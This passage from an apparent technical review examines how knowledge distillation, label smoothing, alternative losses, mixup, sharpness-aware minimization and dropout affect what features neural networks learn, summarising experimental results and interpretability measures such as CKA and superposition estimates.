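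Weaknesses also pass to students. Ojha and colleagues made small changes to images to fool the teacher, then tried the successful ones on the students. These images fooled the independent ResNet-18 44.2 per cent of the time and the distilled ones 48 to 52 per cent, a small increase. In a separate test, images designed to fool an unrelated network affected distilled and independent students about equally, so distillation doesn't just make networks easier to fool. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) found that robustness can pass to students too. A student whose teacher was trained to resist such attacks is more robust than a normally trained network.

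Transfer was weaker between different kinds of network. When a vision transformer taught a ResNet-18, images that fooled the teacher were no more likely to fool the distilled student than the independent one. A student's architecture seems to limit which properties it can acquire from its teacher.

Measuring agreement on normal test images can miss these changes. Stanton and colleagues (2021) found that distilled students agree with their teachers only slightly more than independent students do. Ojha and colleagues found the same on ImageNet, but distillation raised agreement much more on unusual images. On pictures reduced to their edges, some distillation methods raised one student's agreement with its teacher from 12 per cent to at least 30 per cent. The independent student already agreed with the teacher on at least 75 per cent of normal images, which left less room for improvement.

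They also tested whether a student inherits its teacher's unfairness. A student trained without the teacher to classify faces by gender was about equally accurate across seven racial groups. The teacher was more accurate overall but worse on one group. Distillation improved the student's accuracy, but less for that group. The student's training data were the same in both cases, so checking only those data would not reveal the source of the bias.

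All of this evidence is about behaviour. A student that ignores colour more often probably relies on different features, but the experiments don't identify those features or locate them in the network.

### When the student learns a different shortcut

A teacher's influence depends on the examples it labels. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues built images with up to three clues to the correct class: an ordinary photograph, a picture of clothing beside it, and a box of random pixels whose position indicated the class. They varied which clues were present when training the teacher, distilling it, and testing the student. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18s, so size wasn't a factor, and the student learned only from soft targets.

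When the box was informative for both networks, the student learned to use it almost perfectly and neglected the photograph. The teacher also favored the box over the photograph, so here the student copied its shortcut. But a student could also learn a clue that its teacher never used. Suppose the teacher relies on the box, and in the distillation images the clothing always matches the box. The teacher's answers then also match the clothing, so the student can reproduce them from the clothing alone.

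This limits what we can conclude from the earlier linear example. Soft targets can distinguish shape from colour only if the two vary separately in the distillation data. If they always vary together, a student can match every score and still use the wrong one. Wu and colleagues saw this in a second experiment, where the label depended on a hard calculation on binary digits and a simple clue sometimes gave the same answer. Students of a teacher that had learned the hard calculation learned it too, unless the clue was right in every distillation example. They took longer to learn it when the clue was right more often.

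Adding constraints helped in some cases. Contrastive distillation made students less likely to pick up the box when only one of the two training sets contained it, and brought their outputs closest to the teacher's. But these students learned much more slowly, with an accuracy penalty of around 40 per cent by the end of training. In the digits experiment, students learned the hard calculation faster when they also had to match how the teacher's outputs change with small changes to the input. Wu and colleagues warn that these effects depend on the dataset and may not be general.

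### Reasoning models and distilled pretraining

In recent work on language models, "distillation" often means further training on text that a stronger model wrote, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. This trains the student on the words the teacher produced but not on the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives.

Baek and Tegmark (2025) studied such models in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*. They used sparse crosscoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but learn one dictionary for two models, to show which features both models have. According to Haskins and Adams's summary, distillation reshaped the feature space and led to specialized reasoning mechanisms. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found a related change in circuits for competition mathematics. About two-thirds of the attention heads in the original model's circuits and all of the MLPs stayed active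 after distillation, and a substantial number of new heads joined them. Distillation seems to have extended the old circuits more than it replaced them.

These comparisons of a model before and after distillation show that the student changed, but extra training on mathematics without a teacher might have changed it in the same way. The comparisons lack a control in which a copy of the original model is trained for as long on solutions from another source.

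Developers also use soft targets during pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2025) gives Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma as examples. It reports that distilled models improve much more when they can use extra computation when answering a question, but become worse at learning from the prompt, particularly in the way that *induction heads* make possible. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came after it. If a prompt mentions "Mr Okafor" and later contains "Mr", the head raises the probability of "Okafor".

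So soft targets can strengthen one ability and weaken a well-known mechanism. Prediction quality averaged over all text might not reveal the weakening. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation improved predictions by about the same amount at the start of a passage as 1,000 to 2,000 tokens into it. If distillation damaged every use of context, the improvement would probably be smaller later in the passage. But few predictions may depend on exact copying, so this result is compatible with weaker induction heads. Researchers who study induction heads in Gemma or Llama 3.2 should consider that distillation may have affected those heads.

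### Training the student to match internal components

If matching outputs leaves the mechanism open, engineers can add the mechanism to the loss. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, trained students with

L = L_task + λ · Σ (1 − CKA(student head, teacher head))

where the sum covers pairs of attention heads from the circuits for one task, and λ sets the strength of the matching. L_task is the ordinary loss on the teacher's answers. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the students were existing Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

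Wadhwa and colleagues paired teacher and student heads by ablating each one and comparing the resulting performance. They subtracted both models' performance after ablation from the student's baseline, so the baseline cancels out, and they in effect paired heads whose removal left the two models equally accurate. This can pair heads that differ greatly in importance. On one task the teacher starts at 85 per cent accuracy and the larger student at 72, so a student head that contributes nothing would be paired with a teacher head whose removal lowers accuracy by 13 points. They acknowledge that their matching is a heuristic.

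They used two tasks. In entity tracking, the model reads a short description and says which object is in which box. In the theory-of-mind task, it says where a character believes an object is after someone has moved it. The results below are for the 3-billion-parameter student.

| Training of the student | Entity tracking (%) | Theory of mind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 58 |
| All weights, on the teacher's answers | 78 | 63 |
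| All weights, on soft targets | 78 | 63 |
| Circuit heads only, on the teacher's answers | 77 | 62 |
| The same, matching whole layers | 79 | 63 |
| The same, matching randomly paired heads | 63 | 49 |
| The same, matching paired heads (circuit distillation) | 82 | 65 |

The teacher scored 85 and 76 per cent. Circuit distillation came closest on both tasks, though its lead on theory of mind is small. An important control, pairing heads at random, made the student worse than before training. Matching the wrong heads therefore does harm, and the pairing rule must capture something useful despite its flaws.

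Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the student learned the teacher's mechanism, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined the 1-billion-parameter student on new entity-tracking prompts. Training on the teacher's answers alone barely changed the similarity of paired heads, raising CKA from 0.37 to 0.41. Circuit distillation raised it to 0.71, partly because its loss directly rewards high CKA. CKA can also be high when the features differ.

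Other tests don't have that weakness. In the teacher, certain heads attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the named box. The corresponding student heads placed 37 per cent of their attention on the correct object before training, 44 per cent after training on answers, and 56 per cent after circuit distillation. Wadhwa and colleagues also measured how much each head affected the answer in both models. The rank correlation between the effects of paired heads rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with answers alone and to 0.55 with circuit distillation. The student's heads therefore behaved more like the teacher's after training, but still differed substantially.

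A student may be too small to reproduce its teacher's representation. In *Distillation Dynamics*, Tian, Xu and Li trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet with a larger one as its teacher. The student reached 76.99 per cent accuracy when trained with soft targets alone. Training it to match the teacher's last layer as well gave 76.83 per cent, and matching the last eight layers gave 76.69. With longer training, the student that matched the last layer fell about half a point behind the one trained with soft targets alone. Tian, Xu and Li argue that the teacher's late layers spread information across more channels than the student has. Matching early layers did little harm and sometimes improved accuracy very slightly.

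Circuit distillation partly avoids this problem by matching only 11 to 15 per cent of the student's heads. But it requires a known circuit, access to the teacher's activations, and a student that can already do the task to some extent.

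## What do label smoothing and other loss changes do to the last layers?

*Label smoothing* also trains a network on soft targets, but without a teacher, and every photograph of a dog gets the same one. With K classes and smoothing strength α, the target for class k is

t′_k = (1 − α) · t_k + α/K

where t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. In the ImageNet comparison of training changes, label smoothing was the ordinary setting with the clearest effect on a model's errors beyond that of a new seed.

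### Why images of one class bunch together

With ordinary labels, a network can always lower its loss by raising the correct logit further above the others. Label smoothing instead makes the loss lowest at a particular gap. If the smoothed targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each wrong class, that gap is log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.51, and a larger gap raises the loss.

This target also constrains the last hidden layer. Let x be the layer's activations for one image, and let w_k be the output layer's weights for class k, which act as a template for that class. Apart from a constant, the logit for class k is the dot product x·w_k. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, relate this to distance:

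‖x − w_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 x·w_k + ‖w_k‖²

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class, and ‖w_k‖² is usually about the same, so equal logits mean equal distances. A photograph of a dog should therefore lie near the "dog" template and equally far from the other nine. The nine equal gaps between the "dog" logit and the others fix the position of x along nine directions, so every dog must have the same position along them. With ordinary labels, a husky can lie closer to the "wolf" template than a poodle does. With label smoothing, both have a target of 0.01 for "wolf", so removing that difference lowers the loss.

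The argument applies only to directions that affect the output, as with logit matching in co-training, and an image classifier's last hidden layer usually has many that don't.

Müller and colleagues picked three classes at a time and projected the activations onto the plane through their templates. Ordinary training gave broad clusters, while label smoothing gave tight ones arranged in a regular triangle. In some of these networks, the layer's geometry changed even though accuracy barely did (86.8 and 86.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, and 80.9 per cent for both on ImageNet).

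They also compared images of two kinds of poodle with images of a tench, a fish. In the network trained without label smoothing, the representations of the images varied continuously between the poodles and the tench, so one could measure how tench-like a poodle was. Label smoothing erased almost all of this information. The clusters were tightest on the training images, though, and in a CIFAR-100 network at least one cluster spread out again on new images.

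The geometry can't be quite the same in language models. Müller and colleagues found similar clusters in a translation model, but its 512 dimensions were too few for the templates of its roughly 30,000 tokens to all be equally far apart.

### Accurate teachers, worse students

Distillation relies on the resemblances that label smoothing removes. On MNIST, Müller and colleagues trained a teacher with dropout that misclassified 0.67 per cent of test digits, and its student misclassified 0.74 per cent. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59 per cent but the student's rose to 0.91 per cent. Removing the dropout could have contributed to this. They avoided that problem on CIFAR-10 by varying only the smoothing. Students of the smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained directly with label smoothing.

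Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two logits carries about which training image produced it. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with label smoothing, to slightly above log 2 (one bit), the amount needed to tell the two classes apart.

*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes that label smoothing harms students, reporting that better teachers trained with it can still produce better students. It agrees that smoothing erases information and makes images of the same class more alike inside the network. The evidence for this effect on the network is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms students.

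### Higher accuracy and less transferable features

Many changes to the loss, including label smoothing, have this effect. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer to classify photographs from other datasets, such as one of car models. In a separate test, they *fine-tuned* the networks, retraining all the weights on the new task.

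To describe the last hidden layer, they used an index of class separation:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their activations. d_within is the average distance between two images of the same class, and d_total is the average distance between any two images. An R² of 0.35 means that two images of the same class are, on average, 65 per cent as far apart as any two images.

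| Loss | ImageNet (%) | Class separation R² | CIFAR-100, frozen (%) | Cars, frozen (%) | Cars, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 76.9 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid (a yes-or-no question per class) | 77.9 | 0.43 | 75.7 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| Dropout before the output layer | 77.5 | 0.46 | 75.0 | 54.7 | 91.2 |
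| Logits rescaled to a fixed length | 77.8 | 0.52 | 72.9 | 45.4 | 91.2 |
| Extra weight decay on the output layer | 77.7 | 0.57 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 91.5 |
| Penalty on large logits | 77.7 | 0.60 | 72.3 | 48.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax (uses only angles) | 77.9 | 0.64 | 71.3 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 56.3 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

Ordinary cross-entropy has the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best frozen features for both other tasks. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. The exception was a set of pet photographs, where several alternative losses did slightly better than cross-entropy. Twenty-five of the 37 breeds in that set are also ImageNet classes, so features specialized for ImageNet's classes are useful there.

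Changing the temperature of the cosine softmax changes the features without changing ImageNet accuracy. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6 per cent, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1 to 25.7 per cent.

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare 18 networks, with two seeds for each loss as a baseline. The networks were highly similar through most of their depth. Consistent differences between losses appeared only in the last third, from about the 13th of the 16 blocks. The share of neurons active for a given image was also broadly similar across losses until the final stage of the network. In the last hidden layer, it was 93 per cent with ordinary cross-entropy and under 25 per cent with squared error.

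### Results with newer recipes

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, repeated the comparison with a more recent training setup and found the same contraction. They also proposed a different explanation for it. Label smoothing amounts to adding this term to the ordinary loss:

α · (z_correct − z̄)

where z_correct is the correct logit and z̄ is the average of all the logits. When the network is right, the term limits its confidence. When the network is wrong, the term pushes down a correct logit that is already too low. Their method, MaxSup, penalizes the largest logit instead, whichever class it belongs to. The two losses are identical on correctly classified images, so any difference in the features must originate with the images that the network gets wrong during training.

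The results below are for ResNet-50, with distances measured on ImageNet's validation images.

| Training | ImageNet (%) | Distance within a class | Class separation R² | CIFAR-10, frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 76.4 | 0.331 | 0.445 | 81.4 |
| Label smoothing | 76.9 | 0.254 | 0.461 | 74.6 |
| Penalty on large logits | 76.7 | 0.314 | 0.602 | 72.4 |
| MaxSup | 77.7 | 0.300 | 0.497 | 81.0 |

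Zhou and colleagues' results don't fully support their explanation that MaxSup transfers well because it preserves variety within each class. The penalty on large logits preserved more of that variety on validation images but transferred worst. Class separation doesn't explain the results either, since MaxSup separates the classes more than label smoothing does and still transfers better. Both measures are averages over the whole layer, so they don't show which features survive, and transfer probably depends on that.

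The size of the harm also varies between studies. Label smoothing lowered the CIFAR-10 score of the network's features by 6.8 points here, from 81.4 per cent for the ordinary network, but by only 0.8 points in the experiments by Kornblith and colleagues, from 92.4 per cent. Differences in how the two teams trained the networks and the linear classifiers could explain much of this gap.

The changed features did not make networks more robust. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error rate was 35.4 per cent with ordinary cross-entropy, 35.9 with label smoothing and 36.2 with MaxSup. These differences are smaller than the variation between setups.

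### Gone, or harder to read?

*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) attributes the loss of transferability to compression of the information within each class. This compression could remove features or only make them faint. A linear classifier needs large weights to use a faint feature, and it may not learn those weights if data is limited or weights are penalized.

Most of the evidence suggests that label smoothing makes features faint but doesn't remove them. A frozen network trained with it still identified 54.8 per cent of cars among 196 models, where guessing would score about 0.5 per cent. Differences between images of the same class do disappear almost completely in the logits, but mainly on the training set. With squared error, it is harder to tell whether the features remain, because accuracy was only 15.3 per cent. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a nonlinear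 classifier, which gives each image the majority label of its nearest neighbours, and it scored only 9.1 per cent. But this classifier would also miss features that were merely faint, because they hardly affect the distances between images.

Fine-tuning brought networks trained with nearly every loss back to the same accuracy on cars. This fits the CKA result that the earlier blocks are much the same whatever the loss. It doesn't show that the features were still in the last layer, since fine-tuning changes that layer substantially. A probe a few blocks earlier would probably find features that a probe on the last layer misses.

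### Is distillation just label smoothing?

If label smoothing and distillation both work by softening the labels, a teacher may contribute nothing specific. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, argued that distillation is a learned form of label smoothing. Up to a constant, the loss for label smoothing is

(1 − α) · CE + α · KL(u ‖ p)

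where p is the network's prediction and u gives every class the same probability. This is the distillation loss with u in place of the teacher's soft targets, so label smoothing amounts to distillation from a teacher that knows nothing.

Their experiments made this plausible. A fully trained ResNet-18 teacher raised a small student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.4 to 71.1 per cent. A ResNet-18 trained for a single pass through the data, which was only 15.5 per cent accurate itself, raised the student's accuracy to 70.7 per cent. However, 15.5 per cent is far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing, so even the poor teacher could have passed on some rough information about which classes are similar.

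Despite their similar formulas, label smoothing and distillation also differ in how they affect confidence, which Sultan (2023) tested on four text classification tasks in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*. Pulling predictions toward u always makes them less confident, whereas pulling them toward a teacher can make them more or less confident. On a sentiment task, the average entropy of a small model's predictions was 0.11 with ordinary labels, 0.44 with label smoothing and 0.06 with distillation from a larger teacher. Sultan used one seed per setting, but the differences are large. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) takes an intermediate position. With both methods set to give the correct class an average target of about 0.85, it still found extra benefits from targets that vary between images.

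Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, reject the label-smoothing account of distillation because distillation helped much more than label smoothing when the student had little data. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, ordinary training reached 35.4 per cent accuracy. Label smoothing added 0.4 points and distillation added 25.5. However, the teacher had trained on the full dataset, so it could supply information that the student's own images lacked. The comparison is fairer when teacher and student both train on the full dataset, and there distillation still added more, 2.1 points against 0.5 for label smoothing.

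When trained on small fractions of CIFAR-10, distilled students with different seeds had more similar last hidden layers, by CKA, than students trained on labels. This is some evidence that a teacher makes separate runs learn more similar representations, though weak students trained on few labels might differ for other reasons. In language models, the distilled student's hidden layers were often less similar to the teacher's than those of a student trained without a teacher.

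Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about accuracy. They often got the best results by replacing the teacher with uniform targets, which is equivalent to label smoothing. On TinyImageNet with heavily altered training images, a ResNet-50 reached 64.0 per cent accuracy when trained alone, at most 64.4 with a real teacher and 65.7 with uniform targets.

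Only distillation from the real teacher made the student resemble it. Student and teacher disagreed on 19.6 per cent of test images when the student was trained independently, and on 13.6 per cent with strong distillation. With uniform targets, they disagreed on at least 19.5 per cent. Most of the new agreement was on the teacher's mistakes, partly because independent networks already agree on most images that the teacher gets right. As in the earlier distillation experiments, a teacher that had fitted its training images almost perfectly provided little information beyond the labels, and distillation from it barely increased the resemblance.

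*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* pretrains language models without repeating any data, so there is little overfitting for softer labels to prevent. A teacher with the same size and training as the student, but a different seed, still improved the student's predictions on unfamiliar text by 3.5 per cent. The two weakest teachers made the student worse on every measure, even at the lowest weight tested. If the labels' softness were all that mattered, the teacher's quality should matter much less.

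Softer targets can explain part of distillation's accuracy gain, and in some setups perhaps all of it, but not why a student shares its teacher's particular errors. Those shared errors are more directly relevant to which features the student learns.

### Mixup and sharpness-aware minimization

*Mixup* blends training images as well as their labels, so an image made of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". In *For Better or For Worse?*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) proved that mixup and label smoothing can both keep a linear model from relying on a useful feature because that feature varies too much.

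Suppose a model has to recognize cows, and the grass feature always equals 1, while the shape feature ranges from 2 to 6. With ordinary labels and weight decay, the model relies heavily on shape because it separates the classes more widely. With two classes and α = 0.1, the label smoothing loss is lowest when the score is always log(0.95/0.05), about 2.9. A weight of 2.9 on grass produces that score every time, and any weight on shape makes the score vary.

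In Chidambaram and Ge's experiments on image classifiers, label smoothing and mixup failed when such a shortcut stopped working, while ordinary training with weight decay still generalized. But mixup doesn't always narrow what a network learns. They cite earlier proofs that it can learn several features of multi-view data where ordinary training learns only one. In their own proof for linear models, the neglected feature remains in the input and the model gives it almost no weight. Neither that proof nor the accuracy tests show whether a neglected feature disappears from a deep network's hidden layers.

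At each training step, *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) finds the small change to the weights that most raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, measured SAM's effect on feature rank, the number of principal components needed to cover 99 per cent of a layer's variance. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, SAM reduced the rank from 680 to 617 in the last block and from 412 to 346 halfway through. Rank also fell in the other ImageNet models they examined, with one exception at one depth. But these were ready-made public models, and they did not estimate how much rank varies between seeds.

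Unlike label smoothing, SAM clearly affects the middle of the network. Strengthening SAM kept lowering the rank of the features there, even after accuracy began to fall, and forcing a low rank directly did not improve accuracy. In a two-layer network, part of the drop in rank came from neurons that SAM silenced entirely, though other neurons may carry the same features. The cause was less clear in deep networks. The rank measure leaves out the last 1 per cent of variance, so a feature that shrank into that range would no longer be counted, even though it would still be readable. The middle-layer features still worked for classifying images from other datasets, so SAM had not reduced them to only what separates the training classes.

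The choice of loss therefore most affects studies of features in the last hidden layer. If a researcher finds that a classifier barely distinguishes huskies from poodles in that layer, the cause may be label smoothing of 0.1. Repeating the measurement several blocks earlier, or on a second network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, would help to check this.

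## How do dropout and weight decay change the way features are stored?

Dropout and weight decay change how much training penalizes a network for storing a feature, without changing the labels, whereas label smoothing and the other loss changes alter which outputs training rewards.

*Dropout* randomly switches off some neurons at each training step by setting their outputs to zero. At a rate of 40 per cent, each neuron has a 40 per cent chance of being switched off. After training, every neuron stays on, and rescaling keeps the average size of the signals reaching the next layer about the same as during training.

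*Weight decay* shrinks each weight slightly at every step, on top of the adjustment that reduces the loss. In its common form, the shrinkage is

W ← W − η · γ · W

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and γ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, a weight loses 0.1 per cent of its value per step. After 1,000 steps without any push from the loss, only about 37 per cent of it would remain.

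Dropout makes it risky to rely on one neuron. At a dropout rate of 40 per cent, a feature that depends on a single neuron disappears in 40 per cent of training steps. If two neurons each carry the feature, both are dropped in only 16 per cent of steps. *Polysemantic Dropout*, a 2025 paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs to language models, describes the purpose of dropout as promoting redundancy. But extra copies take up room that other features could have used.

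Weight decay mainly suppresses rare features. Suppose one training image in 10 contains a dog and one in 1,000 contains an accordion, and that both features are equally useful when present. The loss then pushes up the weights for dogs 100 times as strongly on average, while decay shrinks both sets of weights at the same rate. With enough decay, the model never learns the accordion feature.

### Counting features by their share of activation

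Testing these ideas requires an estimate of how many features a layer stores. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, get one from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They add up how strongly each item in its dictionary activates over many inputs, then divide by the total for all items. This gives item i a share p_i, from which they compute

H = −Σ p_i · log p_i

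F = e^H

superposition = F / N

H is the entropy of the shares, F is the number of *effective features*, and N is the number of neurons in the layer. F is 10 if ten items have equal shares, and lower if a few of them dominate.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and its SAE has four active items, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is about 1.28, so F is about 3.6. Dividing by the two neurons gives a superposition of about 1.8 effective features per neuron. Any value above 1 means that features have to overlap.

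Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 known features into five neurons. The SAE estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights. The absolute numbers are less trustworthy, because F kept growing with dictionary size when the SAE had only a weak penalty on activation, as the SAE split single features into ever finer ones. They therefore recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way, not as a literal count.

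F also has a problem similar to CKA's, because it depends on how strongly features activate as well as how many there are. If four features start with equal shares, and one grows to 70 per cent of the total while the others shrink to 10 per cent each, F falls from 4 to about 2.6 even though the layer still has all four. A lower F can therefore mean that features have disappeared or just that their shares have become less equal.

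### Why dropout might make neurons polysemantic

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a network as a noisy communication channel. If C is the amount of information a layer can carry without noise, and dropout removes a fraction D of its neurons, a code with no redundancy loses that fraction again at every layer. After k layers, the capacity is about

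C · (1 − D)^k

A redundant code lets later layers restore what dropout removed, so a network with original capacity C and dropout rate D keeps a capacity of about C · (1 − D), regardless of depth. With 20 per cent dropout and five layers, it keeps 80 per cent of its capacity, compared with 33 per cent without redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner conclude that noise favours codes that spread each feature across several neurons over codes that give each neuron its own feature.

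In autoencoders trained on images, the activations generally varied along fewer directions with more dropout, as one would expect if many neurons carried the same information. With each layer's principal components ranked by variance, the variance generally fell faster from one component to the next as dropout increased. Random projections of the layers also captured more of the variation in the input with more dropout.

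This is decent evidence that dropout changes the geometry of a representation. It is weaker evidence for polysemantic neurons, because variance can also become concentrated when a network drops some features or amplifies others. A ranking of variances also doesn't measure how many features each neuron responds to.

### More copies but fewer features

Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced superposition, although one might expect it to increase superposition if it spreads each feature over more neurons. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on a toy task, multi-task sparse parity. Each input has 12 random binary digits, divided into three groups of four, plus a signal that picks one of the groups. The network must report whether the number of ones in that group is odd. The hidden layers had 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9. They ran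 five seeds per setting and used three SAEs per seed.

As the dropout rate rose, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to half. The fall was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant copies of features use up capacity, so narrow networks lose their less important features, while wide networks have spare neurons.

Dropout could reduce superposition while making neurons more polysemantic. Suppose a layer has six neurons and, without dropout, stores six equally strong features with one neuron each. No neuron is polysemantic, and superposition is 6/6, or 1. With dropout, the layer might store only four features but give each one two neurons. That makes eight copies in six neurons, so at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature. Superposition still falls to 4/6, or about 0.67, because the two copies of a feature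 activate together and an SAE can represent them as a single direction.

The explanation also requires that a network short of space drop some features completely rather than store all of them slightly worse. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) provides a framework for this, in which features share a limited number of dimensions and each receives some fraction of one. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a toy model had to compress 32 features, each slightly less important than the one before, into eight dimensions. It dropped the 10 least important features entirely and represented the other 22 well. That model had no dropout, so the result shows only that a shortage of space can cause a model to drop whole features.

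However, Bereska and colleagues didn't hold accuracy constant, and it fell along with the number of effective features. Some of the missing features may be ones the network needed but failed to learn. At a dropout rate of 0.9, a layer of 16 neurons has fewer than two active at a typical training step, so it is unlikely to learn the task well. But performance can also improve as the number of effective features falls. In another of their experiments, F dropped sharply when a network learning modular addition went from memorizing its training examples to solving new ones.

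There may also have been little overlap to reduce. Twelve digits and three task signals may not require more features than the narrowest layer has neurons. The fall in F could therefore be mostly a loss of features from layers where features overlapped little to begin with.

An informal experiment added dropout to the layer that compresses the features in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. With five rare features and two neurons, the original model arranged all five as a pentagon. With dropout, it stored at most four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 40 per cent dropout, the model also reconstructed its inputs less well. But a model without dropout still had much more superposition when its training was stopped at the same level of performance, so worse performance can't fully explain why dropout reduced superposition.

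In the same experiment, the stored features lined up with individual neurons, which complicates the idea that dropout spreads features out. A feature spread across two neurons is less likely to vanish completely, but more likely to lose at least part of its signal. At 40 per cent dropout, both neurons are active at only 36 per cent of steps, while a single neuron is active at 60 per cent. Which arrangement is better presumably depends on whether the rest of the network can work with a partial signal. A toy model that has to reconstruct exact values may be less tolerant than a classifier that only needs to choose the right label.

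Dropout didn't always reduce superposition. When features were common and differed in importance, it led the toy model to store some of the less important ones weakly, which slightly increased the overlap between features.

### Dropout in image classifiers

For networks trained on photographs, the best comparison comes from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. SemanticLens is a method for describing neurons automatically. For each neuron, it collects the images that activate the neuron most and passes them through a separate, pretrained vision model, which places images with similar content close together. Dreyer and colleagues then calculate three scores:

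- *Clarity* is the average similarity between the images that activate a neuron. It is high if they have an obvious common theme.
- *Polysemanticity* is high if the images fall into two groups with different content.
- *Redundancy* is the average similarity between each neuron and the neuron most like it.

In studies with paid volunteers, the first two scores had correlations above 0.74 with human judgments, as did the similarity between neurons used to calculate redundancy.

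Dreyer and colleagues trained four classifiers on 26 ImageNet classes, with and without 40 per cent dropout, and scored the neurons in the layer before the output. Two of the classifiers were ResNets and two were versions of VGG-13, an older and simpler design. One of the VGG-13 versions used batch normalization, which standardizes activations during training.

| Network | Clarity (%), without → with dropout | Polysemanticity (%) | Redundancy (%) |
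|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 → 44.0 | 91.9 → 92.3 | 84.3 → 83.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.1 → 47.9 | 89.6 → 89.9 | 88.9 → 89.6 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 47.1 | 83.3 → 83.7 | 81.6 → 85.1 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | 35.5 → 39.6 | 84.7 → 78.4 | 79.1 → 81.6 |

Dropout barely changed the neurons of the ResNets, but it made those of both VGG networks clearer and more redundant. The study's other experiments show roughly how much these scores vary anyway. In four sets of results for what appear to be the same training settings without dropout, ResNet-50's clarity ranged from 44.3 to 47.7 per cent, so its change of 0.8 points with dropout means little. VGG-13's clarity stayed between 41.8 and 42.2 per cent, so its rise of 5.3 points is hard to attribute to chance.

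The higher redundancy in the VGG networks fits the idea that dropout encourages copies of features. The polysemanticity score hardly changed in one VGG network and fell by 6.3 points in the other, which doesn't fit the claim that dropout makes neurons respond to more unrelated things.

These scores describe what the images that most strongly activate a neuron have in common, which isn't quite the same as what the neuron does. Dreyer and colleagues point out that two neurons can look redundant without being interchangeable. For example, one might respond to a zebra's stripes and another to a fish's, and a classifier needs both to tell the animals apart. So the rise in redundancy doesn't prove that the network stores backup copies. Showing that would require ablating one neuron and checking whether another compensates.

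Clearer neurons may also be less general. Dreyer and colleagues matched neurons between the two versions of VGG-13 and found that most were more specific to one class in the dropout version. One neuron in the ordinary network responded to both feathers and sunsets, while its closest match in the dropout network responded only to flamingo feathers. This fits Kornblith and colleagues' finding that dropout before the output layer makes features less transferable. Neurons this specific are easy to label, but a network full of them may have learned less about features that many classes share, such as feathers.

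Dreyer and colleagues give no accuracies alongside the scores, so readers can't tell whether the clearer VGG networks were also better classifiers. They don't explain the difference between architectures. Dropout had a modest effect compared with a penalty designed to make neurons less active. At its strongest, that penalty raised ResNet-34's clarity from 45.0 to 60.2 per cent and cut its redundancy from 84.4 to 44.8.

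### Weight decay and rare features

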